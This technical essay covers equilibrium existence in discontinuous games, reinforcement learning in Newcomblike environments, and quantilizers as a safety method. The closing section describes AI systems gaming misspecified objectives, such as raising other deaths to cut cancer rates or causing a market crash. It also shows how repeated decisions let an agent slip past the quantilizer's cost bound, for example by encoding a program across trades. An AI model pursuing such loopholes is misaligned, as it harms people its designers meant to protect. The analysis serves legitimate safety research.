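Payoffs in many economic games jump when one price or bid passes another, but an equilibrium still exists. Suppose 30 customers will each pay up to $10 for one item, and two firms with no costs can supply 20 items each. The cheaper firm sells 20 and the other sells 10, but at equal prices each sells 15. No pair of definite prices is an equilibrium, so any equilibrium involves random pricing. At equal positive prices, either firm gains by charging slightly less. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm gains by raising its price closer to the other's, and if both are zero, either firm gains by charging $10.

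In the mixed equilibrium, each firm charges less than p with probability 2 − 10/p, for p between $5 and $10. A firm that charges p then sells an average of

20 − 10·(2 − 10/p) = 100/p

items, so every price in this range earns $100.

In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved a general theorem that covers games like this. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, explains its three conditions on payoffs informally:

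- A player can replace any action with a random one very close to it and lose almost nothing, whatever the others do.
- Payoffs jump only where the players' actions are related in one of finitely many ways, such as being equal.
- The sum of the players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous, so it never suddenly drops in the limit.

Under the first two conditions, a player can spread an action over a small interval so that exact ties have probability zero. The player's expected payoff then varies continuously with the others' strategies. The Sion and Wolfe game meets the second condition, because its jumps lie on two lines, and the third, because the payoffs always sum to zero. It fails the first at the edges of the square. If y is 1, the maximizer ties by choosing 1 but loses by choosing a slightly lower number.

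Dasgupta and Maskin also showed that, under their conditions, equilibria on ever finer grids can converge only to equilibria of the original game. Dixon's (1984) *The Existence of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in a Price-Setting Oligopoly with Convex Costs* extended an earlier pricing result of theirs to identical firms with weakly convex costs, meaning each extra item costs at least as much as the one before.

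Auctions can violate the third condition. In an example from Reny, two bidders have private values for an item, drawn independently and uniformly between $1 and $3. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss breaks ties. Suppose each bidder bids just under $1 if their value is at most $2, and exactly $1 if it is higher. Each expects to gain about $0.625. If the lower bids rise to exactly $1, all bids tie and the item often goes to the bidder who values it less, so each bidder's expected gain drops to $0.50.

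Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, introduced a more permissive condition, better-reply security:

Let x be any strategy profile that is not an equilibrium, and let u be any limit of the players' payoffs as their strategies approach x. Then some player i has a strategy that gives them at least a fixed amount more than uᵢ, even if the other players deviate slightly from x.

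In the auction, a player who always bids $1.125 wins with probability at least 6/7 if the other player's strategy is close enough to always bidding $1. The expected gain is then at least (6/7)·(2 − 1.125) = $0.75, which is more than $0.50 or $0.625. Reny proved that a large class of such auctions meets the condition.

The theorem also requires the strategy sets to be compact and convex, and each player's payoff to be quasiconcave in their own strategy. That is, if the other players' strategies are fixed, the strategies that give a player at least a given payoff must form a convex set. Expected payoffs are always quasiconcave in a player's own mixed strategy, because they are linear in that player's probabilities. But better-reply security then has to hold for mixed strategies, which can be hard to check.

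Checking only definite actions does not show whether a player can protect a payoff against small changes in an opponent's strategy when the opponent randomizes. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) shows this with the Sion and Wolfe game. If the minimizer chooses 1/2, the maximizer can choose 1, and if the minimizer chooses 1, the maximizer can choose 0. Either response gives a payoff of 1, even if the minimizer's choice then moves slightly. But suppose the minimizer chooses 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The maximizer can get 2/3 by choosing 0, but this falls to 1/3 if the minimizer replaces 1/2 with a slightly lower number. No strategy guarantees the maximizer more than 1/3 against all such small changes.

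### Tie rules as part of the solution

Now suppose two firms can each supply all 30 customers, but one has a cost of $2 per item and the other $4. The low-cost firm wants to charge just under $4, which is too low for its rival to match. At exactly $4 it would share the customers, so it wants the highest price below $4, but there is no such price. If all the customers instead buy from the low-cost firm when prices are equal, both firms can charge $4 and neither gains by changing its price.

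Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, made this into a general method. They treat the rule for ties as part of the solution instead of part of the game. Where payoffs jump, the rule may assign any weighted average of the payoffs that occur arbitrarily close by. The permitted payoffs are convex and have a closed graph, like the responses in Kakutani's theorem. Simon and Zame proved that if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are bounded, some rule of this kind gives the game a mixed equilibrium. (The full statement also has mild technical conditions.)

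Changing the payoff at a single point can give the Sion and Wolfe game a value. If K(0, 1/2) is −1 instead of 0, the value is 1/3. The maximizer chooses 0 or 1, the minimizer chooses 1/2 or 1, and each chooses 1 with probability 2/3. If only K(1/2, 1) is changed, to 1, the value is 1/2. The maximizer then chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the minimizer chooses 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Different tie rules can therefore favour different players. Aspect and Ewerhart point out that changing the payoffs does not solve the original game.

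A reflective oracle also breaks ties in whatever way makes an equilibrium possible, but it does so only when an agent is indifferent between its own actions, and it doesn't change the payoffs. With Simon and Zame's rule, the players may care very much how a tie is broken. For example, at $4, the low-cost firm earns $60 if it gets all the customers and $30 if it gets half.

In an auction, the auctioneer may be unable to apply the tie-breaking rule, because it may have to favour the bidder with the higher value, which the auctioneer doesn't know. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, describe a remedy by Eric Maskin and John Riley, who add a second auction for the tied bidders. The winner pays the second-highest bid in that auction, so bidders have no reason to misstate their values.

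Sometimes the special tie rule is unnecessary in practice. The low-cost firm can charge $3.99 and earn $59.70, almost as much as $60. Bich and Laraki prove that whenever approximate equilibria converge like this, some permitted tie rule makes the limit an exact equilibrium. The converse is false, since the Sion and Wolfe game has solutions with a suitable tie rule but no close approximate equilibria without one.

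### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a smoothed version of Nash equilibrium in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, players predict each other's probabilities correctly but do not always choose the best action. In the logit version, player i chooses action a with probability

exp(λ·Uᵢ(a)) / (sum of exp(λ·Uᵢ(b)) over all actions b),

where Uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of a, given the others' strategies. If λ is 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the response approaches the jump to the best action. For any finite λ the response is continuous, so with finitely many actions Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium.

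Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies gets 9 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and the second gets 1 for a mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads half the time and the second chooses heads 10% of the time. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, the probabilities of heads are about 89% for the first player and 31% for the second. With λ = 10, they are about 61% and 10%.

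With n actions, a player in a logit equilibrium can gain at most ln(n)/λ by switching to a best reply. This bound doesn't help when there are infinitely many actions. The Sion and Wolfe game has a logit equilibrium for every λ, because the players' choices are spread over the whole interval and exact ties have probability zero. But however large λ is, one of the players can gain at least 1/21 by switching.

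There are many other ways to smooth a best reply, but Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) give a reason to prefer the logit formula in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*. They assume that players may treat unrelated games separately, and that players never choose an action less often than one with a lower expected payoff. The only solution concepts that meet both assumptions are Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium and some refinements of these.

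Smoothing also changes the equilibria of games in which players act on private information. In a Nash equilibrium, a player might act only if a private number, such as strength, is above a cutoff. Friedman and Gonçalves (2023), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, show that in a class of two-action games, the probability of acting in a quantal response equilibrium instead changes continuously with this number. In that equilibrium, a player who chooses both actions equally often must also be indifferent between them. In data from an earlier experiment, however, they found that such players would have done better, on average, with one of the two actions, so even this flexible kind of smoothing did not fully describe how people played.

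### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution μ and privately recommends to each player their action in it. No player can gain by departing from their recommendation if the others follow theirs. A traffic light works like this for two drivers at a crossing.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem implies that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. In 1989 Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler found a proof that needs only the minimax theorem. They imagine a game between the mediator and a challenger. The mediator picks a probability distribution μ over action profiles. The challenger picks a player and two actions, a and b, and receives the average amount that the player would gain by taking b whenever the mediator recommends a. μ is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no choice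 gives the challenger a positive amount.

By the minimax theorem, the mediator only needs a response to each randomized challenge, which assigns a probability to every possible switch from a to b. For each player, the mediator chooses action probabilities so that the switches move as much probability into each action as out of it. Finding them only requires solving linear equations. The mediator then draws the players' actions independently. The switches leave the distribution of each player's actions unchanged, so the challenger's expected gain is 0.

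The conditions on μ are linear too, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently, although finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

Even with a mediator, the Sion and Wolfe game has no equilibrium. Suppose it had a correlated equilibrium with average payoff v. The maximizer could ignore the mediator's recommendations and choose any fixed x, so no x can earn more than v against the minimizer's overall distribution of choices. Therefore, v is at least 3/7. The same argument for the minimizer shows that v is at most 1/3, which is a contradiction.

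### Players who forget

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when payoffs are continuous. In 2008, Philipp Wichardt gave an example of a finite game with no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, which randomize separately at each decision. The game has imperfect recall, meaning that a player forgets something they knew or did earlier. Harold Kuhn had proved in 1953 that players with perfect recall can do as well by randomizing separately at each decision as by choosing a complete plan at random at the start.

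Emanuel Tewolde and co-authors, who study how hard it is to solve such games, connect them to AI agents that someone copies or simulates. A copy may not know what the other copies have done, much like a person who has forgotten an earlier choice. A small game shows the difficulty. An agent runs as two identical copies that cannot communicate, and each chooses heads with probability p, independently of the other. An opponent chooses heads with probability r. The agent gets 1 if both copies match the opponent and 0 otherwise, and the opponent wants to prevent this. The agent's expected payoff is

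r·p² + (1 − r)·(1 − p)².

This is continuous in p and r. The agent can guarantee at most 1/4, by choosing p = 1/2. The opponent can hold the agent to no less than 1/2, by choosing r = 1/2. There is no equilibrium, and one side can always gain at least 1/8 by switching.

Continuity holds here, so the problem must be convexity. Against r = 1/2, the best replies are p = 0 and p = 1, which both give the agent 1/2, while p = 1/2 gives only 1/4. The set of best replies is therefore not convex, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply, as in the school example with only 0 and 1 permitted at the cutoff. If the copies can see the same coin flip, they can choose heads together half the time, and the game becomes ordinary Matching Pennies. The copies therefore need shared randomness to reach an equilibrium in this game.

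Tewolde and co-authors prove that deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. They also consider a weaker requirement, closely related to the idea of a ratifiable policy, under which each decision is evaluated with the agent's other decisions held fixed. Strategies that meet this requirement always exist. In the example, p = r = 1/2 meets it because neither copy can gain by changing only its own choice, even though the agent would get twice as much if both copies switched to heads.

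## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

People often respond to an agent in less calculated ways than the best replies that game theory assumes. When drivers learn that a type of self-driving car always gives way, some cut in front of it. How well careful driving works for one car on a given day then depends on how cars of its type drive in general, as well as on what that car does.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models environments that respond to the agent's policy as Newcomblike decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, like the standard models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. In a standard model, the reward and the next state depend only on s and a, perhaps with some randomness,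 but in a Newcomblike process they can also depend on π. The process is continuous if the rewards and the probabilities of the next states vary continuously with π.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or that box and a transparent one with a small prize in it. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Bell and colleagues' version, the prizes are worth 5 and 10. If p is the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box, the predictor fills that box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the policy as a whole is worth

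p·10p + (1 − p)·(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to take one box.

### Ratifiable policies

Let q_π(a | s) be the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following π, in an environment that responds to π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable (from here on, just ratifiable) if in every state it takes only actions with the highest q_π. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5, half as much as the best policy.

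Bell and colleagues state that, by Kakutani's theorem, every continuous process has a ratifiable policy. Like Nash's, the proof uses a map from each policy π to the set of policies that take only the best actions given π. A fixed point of this map is a ratifiable policy. Expected payoffs in a finite game are always continuous, but here q_π is continuous in π only because the process is assumed to be.

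Continuity also guarantees that an optimal policy exists, because the expected reward then attains its maximum. Without continuity, either kind of policy can exist without the other.

A ratifiable policy can also be the worst one available. Suppose the agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and 0 otherwise. The three ratifiable policies are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. The last earns 2/3 on average, less than any other policy.

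### Death in Damascus

In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978, a man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there, because Death's appointment book, which is based on highly reliable predictions, already listed Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces versions of the story back to the ninth century or earlier.

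In Bell and colleagues' version, the man goes to Aleppo with probability p, and so does Death, independently. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, so going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) and staying in Damascus is worth 10p. These are equal only at p = 1/2, so the even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, because a policy is worth 20p(1 − p), which is highest, at 5, when p = 1/2.

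Now let Death follow a threshold rule, going to Aleppo if p is above 1/2 and to Damascus otherwise. If p is above 1/2, Damascus is safe and the man should never go to Aleppo. If p is 1/2 or less, Aleppo is safe and he should always go there. So no policy is ratifiable, but an optimal policy still exists. The man survives with probability p if p is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − p otherwise, so the even mixture is still worth 5, more than any other policy.

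Suppose Death also catches everyone who mixes exactly evenly, whichever city they go to. (In 1985, Paul Weirich described a Death who punishes any use of randomness.) A policy with p = 0.499 is worth 4.99, and policies closer to 1/2 are worth more, but at 1/2 the value drops to 0. Policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to a value of 5, but none reaches it. The even mixture means certain death, but it is ratifiable again because both cities are equally bad for someone who follows it.

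Letting the environment choose freely at ties can restore a ratifiable policy without making it optimal. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) describes a game show with two boxes, one containing $100. Opening box A earns an extra $10. The host puts the $100 in box A if the contestant's probability of opening A is below 11/20, and in box B if it is higher. At exactly 11/20, the host puts the money in A with probability 9/20. Each box is then worth $55 on average, so this mixture is ratifiable. If the host used any other probability at the tie, one box would be better and no policy would be ratifiable. But a contestant who opens A with probability 0.54 can expect 0.54·$110 = $59.40. The expected prize approaches $60.50 as the contestant's probability rises toward 11/20, then drops to $55 at 11/20, so this problem has no optimal policy.

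### Predictors who sample

Bell and colleagues assume continuity partly for convenience and partly because they think it holds in many realistic cases. They argue that even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to work out the exact action probabilities, but can always estimate them by sampling, in which case the environment responds continuously to the policy.

For example, suppose Death runs the man's decision procedure n times, where n is odd, and goes to the city that comes up more often. Death goes to Aleppo with probability

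Mₙ(p) = the sum of C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k > n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. This is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous. With one run it is p, which gives the original problem, and with three it is 3p² − 2p³. It always increases with p and equals 1/2 at p = 1/2, so the even mixture is the only ratifiable policy for every n. It is also optimal. If p differs from 1/2 by d, and Mₙ(p) differs from 1/2 by e in the same direction, the policy is worth 5 − 20de.

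This is smoothing, and here the ramp is real because it comes from the way Death makes the prediction. But the ramp gets steeper with more runs, with a slope at 1/2 of 1.5 for 3 runs, about 8 for 101 and about 80 for 10,001. With 10,001 runs, a man who goes to Aleppo with probability 0.49 will find Death there only about 2% of the time. His policy is still worth about 4.9, but going to Aleppo is worth 9.8 and staying in Damascus 0.2. A small error in the probabilities barely lowers the value of his policy but leaves it far from ratifiable.

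Death could also decide during the sampling how many runs to make. If the sampling ends with probability 1 for every p, the response is still continuous. The chance that Death has chosen Aleppo within N runs is a polynomial in p that never decreases as N grows, so its limit is lower semicontinuous. The same is true for Damascus, and because the two limits add up to 1, each is also upper semicontinuous and therefore continuous. So a predictor who only samples cannot apply an exact cutoff, however many samples it takes.

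A predictor who reads the agent's source code doesn't have to rely on sampling. If the program draws a random number and compares it with 0.5, the predictor can read the 0.5 and apply an exact cutoff to it. The sampling argument therefore applies only when the code is too complicated to analyse or the predictor doesn't try. The predictor could also respond to features of the code that don't affect the action probabilities, such as the programming language. Two programs with the same policy could then receive different rewards, which a Newcomblike process cannot represent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) studies environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour.

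Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, gives a more general reason to expect continuity. The laws of physics are plausibly continuous, and a system that obeys continuous laws could not respond discontinuously to an agent's probabilities. But a predictor's response can be continuous and still change completely over a range of probabilities one billionth wide. With such a predictor, a ratifiable policy exists, but an agent that misses it by a millionth is in practically the same position as with a sharp cutoff.

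### What value-based learners converge to

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of such a learner converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. They make two assumptions:

- The learner is greedy in the limit, so the probability that it takes an action with nearly the highest estimate tends to 1.
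- If the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values q_π for the limit policy π.

Common update rules such as Q-learning satisfy the second assumption in continuous processes if the learner tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The proof is that if the limit policy took an inferior action with positive probability, the estimates would eventually show that the action is inferior, and the learner would almost stop taking it.

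In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can therefore only settle on taking both boxes. Its estimates are correct, since the second box adds 5 under any policy, but they don't show what a different policy would earn. But if the learner stops trying some actions, the theorem guarantees only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always taking one box.

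In Death in Damascus, a learner's policy can converge only to the even mixture, which ε-greedy learners, a common type, cannot reach. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries the other. As ε shrinks, its policy is always close to deterministic, so it never settles. Spending half its days in each city wouldn't help, because Death responds to each day's policy. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward on any day is 20·0.01·0.99, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for the even mixture.

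A softmax learner chooses actions by the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, using its estimated values as the payoffs and setting λ = 1/β, where the temperature β falls toward 0. The learner can approach a mixture because, when β is small, tiny differences between the estimates can produce any ratio of probabilities.

Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Under the only ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, the agent goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They set the temperature at step n to n^(−α) and ran the learner for 5,000 steps, with 20,000 runs for most values of α and 510,000 for values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the estimated value of going to Aleppo ended at 5.5 or more. That value is about 6.67 under the optimal policy, but only 5 for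 an agent that always goes there. The learner succeeded reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a kink at α = 0.5, which they believe is real but do not explain.

Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions. The expected reward of action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4·13³·π(aᵢ)·B(π),

where a₄ means a₁, and B(π) is the product of π(aⱼ) − 1/4 over the three actions if all the probabilities are at least 1/4, and 0 otherwise. The process is continuous, and its only ratifiable policy gives each action probability 1/3. Near this policy, however, the second term makes an action more rewarding the more often the agent takes it. If the probabilities are 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, the expected rewards are about 2.06, 1.93 and 1.96, so the learner moves further toward the first action. Once any probability is below 1/4,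 only the first term is left, and it favours each action in turn. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring while its temperature falls to 0 almost surely never converges here. They require the actions to share the same learning rate, and the random rewards to be such that two estimates are never exactly equal.

Learners may also fail to converge in a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each action with the same probability as the agent. In five runs with a softmax learner, the probability of playing rock did not settle. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, even the long-run share of each action kept oscillating, with longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither ever converges, but could not prove it.

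### Ratifiability as a norm

Whether rational choices must be ratifiable is a separate question from what learners do. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey with introducing the concept to the theory of individual choice. Ratifiability addresses an instability in causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose a man in Damascus is trying to avoid Death, who has predicted where he will go. If he thinks Death is probably in Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But deciding to go gives him evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so he should stay, and deciding to stay gives him evidence that Death will be in Damascus.

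Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process. In Death in Damascus, the man raises the probability of whichever action currently looks better, updates his beliefs about Death to match, and compares the actions again. According to Armendt, this always leads to an even mixture if he adjusts continuously. If he adjusts in separate steps, the probabilities can oscillate, much as retraining can, unless the steps get smaller.

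Arntzenius argues that a rational person must end up at such an equilibrium, because she should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. In one of his examples, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He gives himself a 1% chance of being one, so pressing seems worth 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of people in his position who press are psychopaths and that none of those who refrain are. Once he is sure he will press, pressing is worth −89. The two options are equally good when he gives himself a 1/11 chance of being a psychopath, which happens when he thinks he has about a 10% chance of pressing.

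Arntzenius uses Brouwer's theorem to show that an equilibrium exists if beliefs change continuously during deliberation. If there are several equilibria, he requires one with the highest utility, which picks the best policy in the coordination game. On his tentative view, Johnny doesn't use a random device, and the 10% is only Johnny's belief about what he will do. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates beliefs about actions instead of the actions themselves.

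James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion from a principle about evidence, as Armendt explains. An agent who can get relevant information without giving anything up should take it into account before acting, and deliberation keeps providing new information until it reaches equilibrium. At that point the remaining options are equally good, and the agent may pick any of them. Armendt considers the equilibrium requirement unnecessary. He argues that causal decision theory correctly evaluates the options given the agent's beliefs at each moment, and that because deliberation takes time, it can be rational to stop early. He recommends that people who recognize this kind of problem "just pick".

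If Death can predict how a man breaks ties, a man who considers both cities equally good but always breaks ties in favour of Damascus will die there. *Dicing with death*, a post about a related problem, points out that if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. For the even mixture to be a policy and not just a state of mind, that mechanism has to choose each city half the time. A reflective oracle does this by construction, but a person isn't guaranteed to.

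Other critics reject the equilibrium itself. Isaac Levi held that people cannot assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating, which would leave Skyrms's process with nothing to adjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives Joyce's reply that they can, although bets measure these probabilities poorly because betting on one's own action can change it. Plommer objects that no mixture is ratifiable if the predictor foresees the action itself and not just its probability. The article *Death in Damascus* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that an agent at the equilibrium would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. The agent values the ticket at $5.50, but the ticket is worthless because Death always finds the agent.

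Deliberation does not oscillate in Newcomb's problem, but decision theorists disagree about which quantity to maximize. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Arntzenius accepts that people who take one box end up richer, but denies that this makes them more rational. But if a designer can choose an agent's policy before the predictor examines it, that choice affects what is in the box, so the designer has a causal reason to choose the policy worth 10 over the ratifiable one worth 5.

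### Choosing among whole policies

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built agents that choose this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Such an agent keeps a set of possible environments, without assigning probabilities to all of them, and evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set. Aryal and colleagues' agent does this for a finite list of policies, including randomized ones, then picks the best one and draws an action from it.

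Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10 and a predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds an average of 10(2α − 1) dollars to the opaque box but gives up the $1 in the transparent box. Taking one box is better when α is above 0.55, and taking both is better below that. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent made the optimal choice on both sides of this threshold. They report that it also behaved optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

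The agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so these tests do not show that it can learn how an environment responds to its policy. Because there was only one possible environment, planning for the worst case made no difference, and any agent that compared the expected rewards of whole policies would have done as well.

A finite list of policies always contains a best one, even if the environment's response jumps as the policy changes. If Death catches everyone who mixes exactly evenly, an agent that considers probabilities in hundredths would choose 0.49 or 0.51 and get 4.9. A finer list would get closer to 5. But if the reward jumps upward at a single probability that is not on the list, the search will miss it, and a finer list may miss it too.

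## Quantilizers

An agent that compares whole policies and picks the best one is only as safe as the measure it uses to rank them. A designer who asks an AI system to make money on the stock market may forget to mention that it shouldn't cause a crash, and the most profitable plan may cause one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, proposed quantilizers to limit the damage from such omissions. A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions, ranked by utility. The base distribution could be, for example, the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them.

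MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. The system could do this by increasing the rate of another deadly disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A maximizer might choose this plan, but humans almost never would, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

### The cost bound

Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, U(a) its expected utility, and q a number above 0 and at most 1. A quantilizer ranks the actions from highest to lowest U(a) and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to at least q. The last action it reaches is the boundary action. It takes each action above the boundary with probability p(a)/q, gives the boundary action the remaining probability, and never takes the others. With q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it takes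 the best action that has nonzero base probability.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the same agent by a utility cutoff. This definition shows that a quantilizer follows a threshold rule, with separate treatment for actions exactly at the cutoff. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that actions with equal utility can go in any order.

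A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This follows directly from the definition for every action except the boundary action. The boundary action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so if each received p(a)/q, the total would be at least 1. The boundary action receives only the probability left over by the actions above it, which is therefore at most its own p(a)/q.

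Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the designer left out of the utility. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a, then

sum of Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·(sum of p(a)·c(a)).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, whatever the cost function is. For q = 0.1, it is at most ten times as high.

No other agent with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a single action a has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, the guarantee caps the probability of taking a at p(a)/q. The same reasoning applies to every action. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these caps by giving the highest-utility action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

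The proof doesn't assume that the utility or the cost is continuous, so two almost identical actions can have completely different costs. It does need the limit on how far the agent's probabilities can exceed the base probabilities. When there is a continuum of actions, the agent's distribution must have a density of at most 1/q relative to the base distribution. This is stronger than absolute continuity, which only requires the agent to give probability zero to everything that has probability zero under the base distribution.

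A deterministic maximizer on a continuum fails even the weaker condition. Suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 1 and the base distribution is uniform. The maximizer always chooses one particular number, which has base probability zero. If that number has a cost of a million and all others have a cost of 0, the expected cost is 0 under the base distribution but a million under the maximizer. Carey points out that the same problem affects any method that chooses a single action, including one that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human demonstrations.

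Absolute continuity is not enough either. An agent that chooses a with density 1/(2√a) gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under the uniform distribution. But if the cost of a is 1/√a, the expected cost is 2 under the uniform distribution and infinite under the agent's distribution.

A maximizer would have some protection if the cost were Lipschitz with a known constant L. Actions near one with cost h would then also be costly, so the base cost would be at least h²/(2L), provided h is at most L. If L is 1 and the base cost is 0.01, the maximizer's cost is at most about 0.14. A 0.1-quantilizer's cost is at most 0.1 on average, without any assumption about L. Continuity alone would not protect the maximizer, because a continuous cost can have an arbitrarily narrow spike.

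### Splitting the boundary action

With discrete actions, whether the bound holds depends on how the agent treats the boundary action. Suppose four actions have base probability 1/4 each and utilities 10, 8, 3 and 0. Let q be 0.4, and suppose the top action has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0. The expected cost under the base distribution is 1/4, so the bound is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

| Rule | Probabilities of the top two actions | Expected cost | Expected utility |
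|---|---|---|---|
| Split the boundary action | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.625 | 9.25 |
| Take only whole actions that fit within q | 1 and 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Round up to two whole actions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

Splitting meets the bound exactly. Taking only the whole actions that fit breaks the bound, because the agent then always takes the top action, making it four times as likely as under the base distribution when the limit is 2.5. Rounding up is equivalent to using q = 0.5, which keeps the bound but loses some utility.

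Splitting also makes the expected utility continuous in q. The expected utility under splitting falls gradually to 9 as q rises toward 0.5. If the agent takes only whole actions that fit, the expected utility stays at 10 until q reaches 0.5, then drops to 9.

### Costs that the bound misses

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is safe, and it assumes that c is never negative. Suppose half of the actions people ordinarily take do 100 units of harm that the utility ignores, and the other half do 100 units of good, so c averages 0 under the base distribution. If all the harmful actions rank higher, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only those and does 100 units of harm. Carey proves that if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, sampling from the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

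Repetition weakens the bound too. Suppose an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent uses q = 1/8 in each game separately, both numbers are always at least 0.875. Such pairs have a base probability of 1/64, so the expected cost of a harm that occurs only with them is 64 times as high as under the base distribution. If the agent instead treats the pair as one decision with q = 1/8, it samples from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no expected cost rises by more than a factor of 8.

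The difference becomes enormous over many decisions. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, with a base probability of 1/2 for each. No single trade can become more than twice as likely. But a million trades could encode a computer program, one bit per trade, that another machine might run. That sequence could become 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

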